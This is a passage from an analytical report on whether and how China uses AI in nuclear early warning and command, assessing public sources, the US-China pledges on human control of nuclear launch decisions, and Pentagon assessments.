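The PLA's lack of combat data matters more for some tasks than for others. Software that forecasts demand for spare parts can learn from peacetime flying. Ship-recognition software needs images and radar returns from foreign warships, which the PLA can collect without a war because those ships regularly sail near China. Predicting an enemy commander's decisions is the hardest task, because people behave differently in combat. The lack of combat data doesn't have to delay fielding, so the PLA could issue decision-support software to every headquarters next year without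 knowing whether its advice was good.

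## AI in China's nuclear early warning and command

The lack of combat data is most extreme in nuclear warning, because no one has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack from which a model could learn. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. China publishes the principles behind its nuclear forces but few details of its NC3, which is one of the least publicly known parts of its military. Most public evidence therefore comes from foreign specialists who read PLA textbooks and engineering papers.

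### Who can order a launch

According to Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, the first priority of China's leaders is to control when the PLA puts nuclear weapons on alert or uses them, and their second is to have a command system that still works after an attack. Cunningham describes several separate ways of communicating with the mobile land-based missile forces and says China probably has technical locks against unauthorized use. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, sees no definitive evidence of such locks but thinks China could probably build them. Kania also judges that in all likelihood only Xi could authorize a nuclear attack.

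The PLA would fight a conventional war through five regional theatre commands. In a nuclear campaign, orders would "most likely" go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to a 2024 study by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research centre (cited in Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). A shorter chain is faster and leaves fewer officers who could delay an order or issue their own.

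The CASI study describes a network of radars and satellites whose warning data the PLA would collect and analyse at theatre command posts, which also run conventional operations. An enemy that bombed one of these posts in a conventional battle might therefore unintentionally disable part of the nuclear warning system. In 2019, Kania knew of no nuclear units connected to the PLA's shared command platform, but saw signs that some of the underlying systems depended on one another.

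China's newer submarine and bomber forces make central control harder. Very-low-frequency radio can reach a submerged submarine but carries little data, and a crew that hears nothing can't easily tell whether headquarters has sent no message or has been destroyed. Kania expected the commission to command these forces directly too.

### The move towards launch on warning

For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. A false alarm was less dangerous under that plan, because China would not fire until warheads had exploded. Launch on warning means firing back after sensors detect an attack but before it lands, so that the enemy can't destroy the missiles in their silos. Chinese sources call it an "early warning counterstrike". Kania notes that some authoritative PLA texts describe it as compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons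 first, since the other side would already have fired.

In 2019 China's warning system consisted of ground radars on its own territory, according to Cunningham. It now includes infrared satellites, and the Heritage Foundation, drawing on the Pentagon's December 2025 report, writes that China probably launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. These satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The PLA has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles from the DF-31 family, very likely for early warning counterstrikes. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising this capability for the rest of the decade, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

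Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its change in doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. That seems right. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, which indicates how much damage it could do but not how fast it would act. How the PLA stores the warheads matters more. In 2019 Kania reported that the Rocket Force kept them apart from their missiles. Launch on warning would require at least some to be fitted in peacetime, since crews would hardly have time to fit them after a warning.

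An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China, so a satellite alert after four minutes leaves about 26 to check the warning, decide, send the order and launch. A ground radar detects the warheads much later. If it detects one 4,000 kilometres away, approaching at 7 kilometres per second, only about nine and a half minutes remain. Waiting for the radar to confirm the satellite alert would therefore use up most of the time that alert provides. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. AI's main attraction in nuclear warning is that it might save minutes at several steps.

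### Where AI could enter the chain

Early warning begins with infrared satellites, which must distinguish the heat of a rocket engine from forest fires, gas flares and sunlight reflected off clouds. A model trained on earlier images could learn to make that distinction. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, by Richter and Tom, reports that researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy published studies in 2019 and 2020 on what causes false alarms in these satellites and how to suppress them. Three other Chinese experts proposed in 2021 that warning systems should combine several scans before reporting a target. Software would predict where a real object should appear next and look for it there, a test that random noise would usually fail. This method is closer to conventional statistics than to modern AI. The papers are evidence of research,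 but no public evidence connects them to software on a satellite in orbit.

In sensor fusion, a computer combines readings from several sensors, so that a hot spot seen by a satellite and a radar echo become a single track. Richter and Tom cite papers from 2017 and 2018 in which PLA-affiliated authors used AI-assisted models to recognize ballistic missiles from several sensors' measurements. Another team, from two PLA units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a fusion system to make recognition faster and more automatic. At an air show in 2018, the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation advertised warning systems with "multi-source fusion", meant to support both missile defence and "strategic counterattacks". Kania found only limited technical information about these systems.

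Officers then have to determine what the objects are, where they will land, who fired them, and whether they are part of an attack. AI could help by predicting the objects' paths. Saalman cites a report that the Early Warning Academy has worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight instead of following the regular arc of a ballistic missile. Such a model could be trained only on data from test flights, space launches and simulations.

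The step after assessment is to prepare options for the leadership, such as waiting, dispersing the mobile launchers or firing back. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes Chinese scholars who expect AI to generate possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. PLA tenders for decision-support software suggest that some units want this kind of tool for conventional war, but that is poor evidence about nuclear planning. Kania also cited reporting that the navy would add AI decision support to the computers of its nuclear submarines to reduce the load on their commanding officers. Many nuclear submarines are nuclear-powered but carry no nuclear missiles, so this software might have nothing to do with nuclear options either.

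Authorization follows, and here there is no public evidence of AI at all.

Cunningham describes an "automated command and control network" that lets top leaders skip levels of the chain of command when sending orders to missile crews. Kania explains that "command automation" is a PLA term for networked systems that carry orders, combine intelligence and monitor units. The PLA has been building these systems since the 1990s, and the term does not mean that they use AI. AI could help such a network route messages around damaged links or detect an intruder, but no public source shows it doing so for nuclear orders.

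| Step | What AI might do | Best public evidence in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Separate missile plumes from fires and sunlight | Published research on false alarms |
| Fusion | Combine satellite and radar readings | Published research and a manufacturer's advertising |
| Attack assessment | Predict paths and spot decoys | Reported research on hypersonic gliders |
| Options | Draft and compare responses | Scholars' proposals |
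| Authorization | Recommend or take the decision | None |
| Transmission | Reroute messages, detect intruders | An automated network, with no sign of AI |

### Testing the SIPRI survey

Saalman's survey, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in February 2026, is the broadest public list of possible AI in China's nuclear forces. In the summary, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile and hypersonic gliders. In the same sentence, Saalman lists decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early warning platforms and two bombers, the H-6N and H-20. Because the sentence appears under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, most readers would conclude that all this equipment already contains AI.

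The main chapter is much more cautious than the summary, which makes possible uses of AI look like established ones. Saalman writes in the chapter that AI "has the potential to" improve missile guidance, and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The chapter says the DF-26's precision "would be enhanced" by pattern recognition, which doesn't establish that the missile has any. Saalman explains that the chapter covers the systems with the "strongest potential" for AI, and that details of the AI are not always available.

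In Chinese military contracts, "early warning" can refer to cyberattacks rather than missiles. In November 2020, the PLA's Strategic Support Force reportedly awarded the company EverSec a contract for an AI-based "cyber threat sensing and early warning platform". Such a platform monitors computer networks for hackers. The contract, like nearly all the Chinese purchases in the survey, comes from the 2020 records that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected.

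| Chinese example | Basis for it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EverSec's cyber-threat platform | Reported contract, 2020 | Documented purchase, but not missile warning |
| Target recognition with data from several radars | State firm's research from 2015 | Documented research, use unknown |
| Predicting the course of hypersonic gliders | Reported work at the Early Warning Academy | Documented research, use unknown |
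| Jilin-1 satellite | Reported 95% precision in identifying small objects, 2022 | Documented use on a commercial satellite |
| Taijing-4 03 radar satellite | Saalman writes that it "is believed" to belong to a group with AI processors | Inferred |
| DF-26 missile | It is meant to hit moving ships, and pattern recognition would help | Inferred |
| Guidance of China's own hypersonic gliders | Their speed and manoeuvres favour autonomy | Inferred |
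| H-6N and H-20 bombers | AI "may" assist their crews | Merely possible |
| CJ-10 cruise missile | "Potentially" uses AI for targeting | Merely possible |

None of the documented examples is a working AI system for nuclear warning or command. The two research projects come closest. Saalman cites the work on hypersonic gliders as evidence that China's own gliders may steer with AI, but a tool that predicts a glider's course seems more useful for tracking an enemy's gliders. The work therefore belongs under early warning, for which the survey has few other examples.

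Some details also need checking. Saalman's summary lists the two satellites under "simulation and modelling", but the chapter describes them as tools for collecting and analysing images. Saalman dates a Chinese satellite's tracking of an American aircraft carrier to May 2022 and the news about Taijing-4 03 to May 2024, but the footnote for both cites an article from April 2022.

Evidence for AI in missile guidance has become somewhat stronger since the survey. Stanciuc, summarizing the New York Times review of Chinese studies, writes that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. If so, a use that was previously inferred is now being tested. It still has little to do with command, because guidance software matters only after someone has decided to launch. The DF-26 can also carry conventional warheads, which are the obvious choice against ships.

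Saalman's survey is still a useful guide to where China's nuclear program might be using AI. It covers the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads and has published AI research on particle imaging and materials. Saalman also reports that China's submarine-launched ballistic missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3, don't feature in the country's public discussions of AI.

### Two sensors or one fused verdict

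The American military requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates, a rule called "dual phenomenology". A satellite detects the heat of the engines, and a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile or warhead. Because the two rely on different physics, the same fault or natural effect seldom affects both. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for American missile launches, but ground radars detected no missiles.

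China now has both kinds of sensor, so it could follow the same rule, but Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't. They argue that the PLA cares more about speed, and that its interest in fusing sensor data could undermine the rule even if China has formally adopted it.

The following numbers are purely illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each mistake a harmless event for an attack once in 1,000 times. The chance that both are wrong is:

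P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in one case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in one case in a million. A single AI model might instead take in all the data and produce both the "satellite" and "radar" readings on the commander's screen. If the model mistakes a rocket test for an attack, both readings will show an attack. The second reading then adds no protection, and the rate of shared false alarms rises back towards one in 1,000.

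| Chance that the second reading repeats the first one's error | False agreement | If there are 1,000 confusing events a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 (partly shared) | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 10 years |
| Certain (one model drives both) | 1 in 1,000 | Once a year |

Real sensors are never perfectly independent, because a satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a rocket that officers then mistake for a weapon. A good model that fuses their data should make fewer mistakes than either sensor alone, and it can keep working if one of them fails. The danger arises when officers see only the fused result, without the separate readings. An officer with ten minutes left might well trust a screen that shows an attack with 99% confidence and not ask what each sensor detected.

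Requiring two sensors to report an attack also makes it more likely that a real one will be missed. If each sensor independently misses one attack in 100, the two-sensor rule will miss about two in 100. A state with a small arsenal and a much stronger opponent may fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. Kania adds that China has less experience of false alarms than the United States or Russia.

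The evidence that China lacks the rule is weaker than this argument suggests. Richter and Tom found that Chinese papers on false alarms propose technical fixes, not political or procedural safeguards, but engineering papers are unlikely to describe launch procedures. Fusion research can also serve missile defence, where speed matters and a false alarm wastes an interceptor instead of starting a nuclear war. Richter and Tom also report that a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. That is more worrying, although how much more depends heavily on whether the measures were redundant passwords or second checks on the warning.

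Richter and Tom acknowledge that no outsider can judge this with high confidence, and they list signs that would change their minds. These include evidence that fused results only advise officers and don't form the basis for nuclear use, and a design with separate algorithms for each type of sensor, which would keep the readings independent. They would also expect China's leaders to talk more about false alarms. They found few such signs. Separate algorithms would help only if their developers also kept the training data and assumptions separate, because models trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes.

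Cruise missiles and stealth bombers make the rule harder to apply. They give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and don't follow a predictable arc. Many can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so even perfect detection wouldn't show which type is on board. Richter and Tom conclude that the PLA probably wants to spot them to shoot them down rather than to launch a nuclear counterstrike before they arrive.

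### The Chinese debate on stability

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI would make a nuclear crisis more or less dangerous. Among the optimists, Chen and Zhu argued in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, summarized by Saalman, that nuclear rivals struggle to guess each other's intentions and that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable, reduce misjudgement, and help inspectors check arms control agreements. According to the Jamestown Foundation, others think AI could screen large amounts of data for overworked commanders and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time.

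The value of the extra time AI could give leaders depends on the quality of the model. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, warned in 2025 that AI in nuclear control systems lacks transparency, so leaders might doubt its output in an emergency. If they can't see why the software reports an attack, they may use up the extra time debating whether to believe it. The Jamestown Foundation also describes fears of deliberate deception. An enemy that knows which signs a model uses to detect an attack can hide them before a real attack or fake them when no attack is coming. Fake videos of senior leaders could also mislead intelligence analysts.

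Another worry is that American AI could find the weapons China needs for retaliation. China has long relied on mobile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding. Chen and Zhu pointed out that AI could make the threat of retaliation less credible even without finding every launcher. A state that doubts its missiles will survive has a reason to fire them early, build more of them, or rush unsafe AI into service. Chen and Zhu suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and deceiving its algorithms, but recognized that such defences could lead to accidental escalation. They had some hope for AI in warning but considerable fear of AI in targeting.

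The fear of AI-aided targeting persists. Stanciuc quotes two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science who wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". They were describing a possibility, not measured performance, and faster computers wouldn't force a president to decide in 90 seconds. The claim could still affect Chinese planning, because officers who believe it have a strong argument for launch on warning and for faster Chinese software.

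Chinese writers disagree about whether drones could find and destroy China's nuclear forces. A 2021 PLA Daily article suggested that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation. Sceptics writing in a Chinese international relations journal had already argued in 2020 that drones with conventional explosives would do little damage to hardened silos and lack the range to search remote mountains for launchers. China also has only six missile submarines in service, and cheap underwater drones could wait for them at the narrow passages they have to use, but critics doubt that anyone could deploy enough drones to cover the open ocean.

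The sceptics are probably right that drones alone can't disarm China, but AI might be most useful for finding launchers in satellite images and radio intercepts, while fast missiles destroy them. The outcome would then depend on how often satellites pass over a launcher and how quickly it can move, as well as on decoys, tunnels and jamming. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how a real Chinese launcher force would fare.

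AI-assisted hacking worries both countries. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argue that an attack that paralyses nuclear command would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially under launch on warning, because identifying the attacker takes longer than a missile flight. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the two governments might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The AI causing such a crisis might not be part of any country's nuclear command system.

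### AI in the launch decision itself

No public evidence shows that China has given AI a role in deciding to launch nuclear weapons. In 2019 Kania found no "unambiguous evidence" of AI in China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The later studies add research papers and proposals for using AI in the steps before a launch decision, but nothing for the decision itself. Xi has also agreed with an American president that people should keep control of that decision.

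Richter and Tom consider an automated retaliation system unlikely. One reason is that a PLA Daily author argued against such systems in 2021, citing false alarms in the United States in 1980 and the Soviet Union in 1983. A stronger reason is that since the 1960s China's leaders have not wanted generals to be able to launch nuclear weapons without permission, so they are unlikely to give that power to software. The main argument for such a system is that a surprise attack could kill the leadership before it could respond. The Soviet Union explored a fully automatic "Dead Hand" for this reason, though the system it reportedly built, Perimetr, kept a human involved.

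The lack of documents is much weaker evidence than the leaders' motives. Its weight depends on how likely documents would be to appear if the system existed. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that someone puts the chance that the PLA uses AI in nuclear warning at 50%. Finding no clear public traces should lower that estimate to about 9% if such a system would leave them 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would leave them 10% of the time.

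Any use of AI in China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be hard for outsiders to detect, because secret contracts and software leave few public traces. Even in the United States, the public record leaves much unclear about which parts of nuclear command use AI.

The same secrecy makes it hard to say how much a human decision would protect against a faulty model. As the Jamestown Foundation points out, China could use AI to process warning data and still leave the decision to people. Xi might then have full authority to refuse a launch, but only a few minutes to do so and no way to see the raw data behind the warning.

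## China's statements on human control of nuclear weapons

China's three main public texts on keeping weapons under human control date from 2021, 2024 and 2025, and only the 2024 text names nuclear weapons. A pledge like this is decent evidence of what a government is willing to be held to, but weak evidence of how its equipment works.

### "Relevant weapon systems"

The earliest text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). CNA reports that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented it that December at a UN conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In its key sentence, the paper states, "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", and asks countries to ensure that people can suspend the weapons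 at any time.

China did not define "relevant". The setting suggests it meant conventional weapons, since the CCW doesn't cover nuclear ones. In a later working paper for the same forum, China (2022) also used the phrase when discussing the laws of war. But the 2021 text doesn't exclude nuclear weapons. The line also advises all countries rather than describing how the PLA operates.

### The Lima statement

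In 2021 an American commission on AI recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. Saalman cites a report that this was partly because the Americans wanted to manage competition, while the Chinese wanted fewer limits on technology transfers. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had also resisted nuclear arms talks for months.

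On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

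Each government published its own account of the meeting. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Commerce, 2024), the English version that China released, uses the same nuclear wording. The Chinese wording, in a Xinhua report by Han and Yang, could also mean that the two countries should stick to a decision to have humans control nuclear use, but the practical difference is small.

The American readout adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Both Chinese versions omit this, but China probably didn't disagree, because it had used almost the same words in its 2021 paper.

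China's leaders already control nuclear use tightly, so they gave up little by making the pledge. Outsiders learned only a little more from it about the leaders' preferences, and nothing about the PLA's software.

### The decision and the steps before it

Read strictly, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not detecting an attack, assessing it or drawing up options. If software did all three and Xi then ordered the counterstrike it recommended, China would still be complying with the statement. Qi similarly says that managing AI at the strategic level involves far more than "controlling the button", because AI enters large human-machine systems at many points.

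Automatic retaliation is a harder case because neither readout defines "human control", which leaves it unclear whether the pledge allows such a system. A leader might switch one on during a crisis, and it might fire hours later when sensors detected explosions in Beijing. A human would have decided to activate it, but without knowing what would eventually trigger the launch.

American policy is broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" should cover at least some of the warning and assessment, and "executing" should cover sending the order. The policy doesn't ban AI from those steps, and having an officer review a model's output before it reaches the president would probably satisfy it. It is less clear whether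 using software to filter raw satellite data counts as a critical action.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, repeated the promise to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He also said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The United States therefore openly plans to use AI in the steps before a decision, which the Lima statement permits.

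The 2022 policy comes from the Biden administration. According to Saalman, the Trump administration released no posture review in 2025 and, as of February 2026, had not explicitly overturned the previous one. Cotton's testimony came two months into Trump's second term, so it is fairly good evidence that the policy survived the change of president, though a later administration could still change it.

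### Did China retreat in 2025?

On November 27, 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The chapter on AI, in the full text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This wording adds "all" to the 2021 phrase but omits the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

The nuclear chapter doesn't mention AI. It refers to "reliable technical means" of preventing unauthorized launches, which might include the locks that foreign specialists have looked for. It also lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving, and AI could help with both without breaking the Lima pledge.

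One reading is that China has backed away from the pledge. Saalman sees the return to the broader phrase as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The white paper was a natural place to repeat the pledge, since the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear weapons policy in about 20 years. The white paper's nuclear chapter mentions a 1998 declaration in which China and the United States said they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, but neither that chapter nor the one on AI mentions Lima.

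The other reading is that the specific pledge still stands, because a more general document does not cancel it. The drafters may have reused familiar language. China had used the phrase "relevant weapon systems" in UN forums for years, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still cited the 2021 paper in an April 2025 statement. Rust (2025) argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that detailed nuclear transparency was never likely. The broader phrase could even be stronger, because if nuclear weapons count as "relevant", China wants humans to control the whole weapon system and not only the decision to use it.

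The second reading seems more likely. China has not publicly withdrawn the pledge, and in June 2026 the Chinese scholar Qi still described it as an important political foundation for cooperation. The omission still matters a little, because China made the pledge with a president who left office two months later, and a promise is easier to drop when neither side repeats it.

### What the 2026 meetings added

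Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on September 25, 2026. Xi said that the world's two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) describes a more modest agreement to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Neither account includes a new nuclear pledge.

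Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that "SI" makes ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

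This understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war, but it is weaker because an officer can be "involved" by launching a drone swarm and watching it, yet have little control over it. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike is a major military action.

Taken literally, Bessent's first phrase would also conflict with American policy. The Pentagon avoids the term "human control" for conventional weapons and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", reasoning that nobody can supervise a guided missile until impact. The narrower version, about major actions, is therefore probably closer to what Washington meant.

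Bessent's remarks are a spoken summary from the US side, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A matching Chinese text would give the understanding the same standing as the Lima statement. The leaders' next chance to agree on such a text is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

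| Text | What it promises or asks for | Names nuclear weapons? | Steps covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" | No | Unclear |
| US posture review, 2022, and testimony, 2025 | A human "in the loop" for critical actions | Yes | Informing, making and executing the decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control over the decision | Yes | The decision |
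| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | No | Unclear |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Human involvement in major military actions | No | Unclear |

### Why China stays out of joint declarations

In 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which 60 countries have endorsed. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a Call to Action in 2023 and a more detailed Blueprint for Action in 2024, which 63 countries endorsed. Saalman writes that China and India have joined none of the three, although press reports in 2023 listed China among the Call to Action's signatories. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the 2026 REAIM summit in Spain.

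China's stated reason is that the UN should write the rules, with every country taking part and developing countries having more say. The white paper rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by "certain country blocs" and objects to using such rules as an excuse for sanctions. Both the 2021 paper and the white paper also oppose "drawing ideological lines" and call for removing barriers to technology, which presumably include American export controls on chips. On autonomous weapons, China told the UN in 2024 that it would accept a legal instrument prohibiting the "unacceptable" kind.

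Qi sympathizes with this approach and argues that the Chinese and American positions do not fundamentally conflict in spirit. Qi wants the two countries to support common principles through the UN or the five permanent members of the Security Council.

The objection to blocs is reasonable for the Political Declaration, which Washington wrote, but weaker for the REAIM summits, which countries outside the West have helped to host. A less generous explanation, which could also be true, is that UN talks on weapons move slowly and usually need consensus, so China can support strict rules there without having to follow any for years.

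China probably does not object to the principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. It declined to endorse the Blueprint of September 2024, which emphasizes such control, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden on much the same principle. The forum, or something else in the Blueprint, may explain the difference.

### Checking a promise about software

Outsiders can't verify any of these promises the way they verify limits on missiles. They can count silos from satellite images and send inspectors to look inside. But a computer looks the same from the outside whether its program only advises an officer or sends the order itself. Technicians could also show inspectors one version of the program and install another later. No nuclear state would let a rival read the real code, because any flaw in it could help an attacker.

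Inspectors could not verify human control even with full access to the code, because control also depends on how people behave. Inspectors would also need to know what the officers see, how many minutes they have to decide, and whether they ever overrule the machine. An officer who approves every alert within five seconds is formally in the loop but adds almost no protection.

The 1998 promise on targeting had a similar weakness. Crews can load new target data into a modern missile quickly, and satellites cannot detect the change. The promise had some diplomatic value, but neither side could rely on it in a crisis.

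China has led the five permanent members' work on two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, and a partial check could start with a definition of "human control" in a future edition. Each government could then state which steps always include a person, and whether that person sees the satellite and radar readings separately or only a combined result. Saalman similarly suggests organizing talks around particular uses of AI, because public information on those uses is easier to compare than official policies.

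Qi proposes limited sharing of testing methods and safety information. For example, each side could explain how it tests warning software against false alarms, or let visitors watch officers respond to a simulated false alarm. The host could stage the demonstration, but it would still need a procedure for handling false alarms.

Qi also wants a channel for reporting AI failures, limited to establishing whether a problem is real, local, faked or spreading. The two sides would quickly share when the problem happened, what it affected, who seems responsible and what they have done to contain it. The incident channel from the September summit could serve this purpose if it includes the militaries.

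China may accept some of these measures. It insists that nuclear transparency be voluntary and puts openness about intentions and policies first, so it would probably reject inspections but not written explanations or warnings. It notified some countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and it has a launch notification agreement with Russia. Such explanations and warnings would not expose a secret program, but a government that lied would have to keep its manuals, training and exercises consistent with the lie, and foreign intelligence agencies would have some chance of spotting a mismatch.

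## What US government reports conclude about China

US intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and photograph equipment that China never displays, so they may have much of the information missing from public sources. The government publishes some of its conclusions every year, but rarely the evidence behind them.

### The Pentagon's annual report

The most detailed of these publications is the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, released on December 23, 2025. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.) The Pentagon had apparently not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026.

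The Pentagon's key statement on adoption is that, as of 2024, China's defence industry was "researching, developing, and delivering AI capabilities to the PLA". It presents delivery, a stage that usually leaves no public trace, as a fact. However, it doesn't name a product, a unit or a quantity, so the statement could cover anything from one translation program to targeting software in every brigade.

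The Pentagon judged the AI features that Chinese companies advertised in 2024 to be either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. At the Zhuhai air show that November, the companies showed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control accompanying drones, and truck-mounted launchers for uncrewed aircraft. Drones and vehicles with supposed AI navigation generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer by remote control or supply a lot of other input. This judgment covers only what the companies chose to advertise, so the PLA could have better systems in secret.

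The Pentagon writes that the PLA is "still developing" its theory and concepts for intelligentized warfare and kept experimenting throughout 2024. The PLA's main operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, has appeared in its writings since 2021. It calls for linking sensors and command posts into one network, finding weak points in the American military, and attacking them with all the services together. AI would sort the data fast enough for commanders to act on it.

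| What the Pentagon writes | Stage | Stated likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry is delivering AI to the PLA | Delivery | None, stated as fact |
| AI will speed up decisions in Multi-Domain Precision Warfare | Plan | None |
| The PLA is working to add more AI to its wargames | Development | "Almost certainly" |
| The PLA is "investing in and fielding" technologies that include automated detection and tracking from satellites | Perhaps fielding, but may not be AI | None, stated as fact |
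| Commercial AI will help the PLA's cyber forces | Forecast | "Probably" |
| State-affiliated hackers have used AI for reconnaissance and for deceiving people | Use, though not necessarily by the PLA | None, stated as fact |
| An online influence campaign linked to China's police ministry has spread AI-generated content | Use, outside the PLA | "Almost certainly" |

In American intelligence reports, "probably" conventionally means a chance of about 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% or more. These terms describe how likely a claim is to be true, not how good its sources are. The Pentagon gives no confidence levels for its statements on AI, so readers can't tell whether a claim comes from an intercepted order or a journal article. A claim can also be almost certain but have little content, such as the claim that a large military is "working to" put more AI into its wargames.

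The Pentagon's report was already out of date on AI when it came out. Most of its AI passages describe 2024, whereas the first known PLA tender for DeepSeek dates from February 2025. The report discusses DeepSeek's chips, but not the PLA's requests for its models.

According to the Pentagon, limited access to high-performance chips held back China's AI industry in 2024, but DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Huawei had used shell companies to get about two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for its Ascend 910B from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These quantities far exceed what the PLA needs to run existing models, which fits the view that export controls mainly limit the training of new ones.

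### Did the Pentagon change its mind?

DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes what the 2024 and 2025 editions of the report say about generative AI. In the 2024 passage, the Pentagon treated the technology mainly as a way to make fake media. It noted complaints by Chinese military researchers that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content. Generative AI offered a "potential technical solution" to this shortage.

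In 2025 the Pentagon listed more uses, including writing code for cyber operations and answering questions for decision-makers. It also judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, but that change concerns civilian companies. Its assessment of military use changed much less between the two editions. In 2025 it still said only that the PLA has an "opportunity" to put private-sector breakthroughs into its systems.

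Editions can also differ for editorial reasons. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the latest edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out much of the usual background. A topic may therefore be missing because the Pentagon had nothing new to add.

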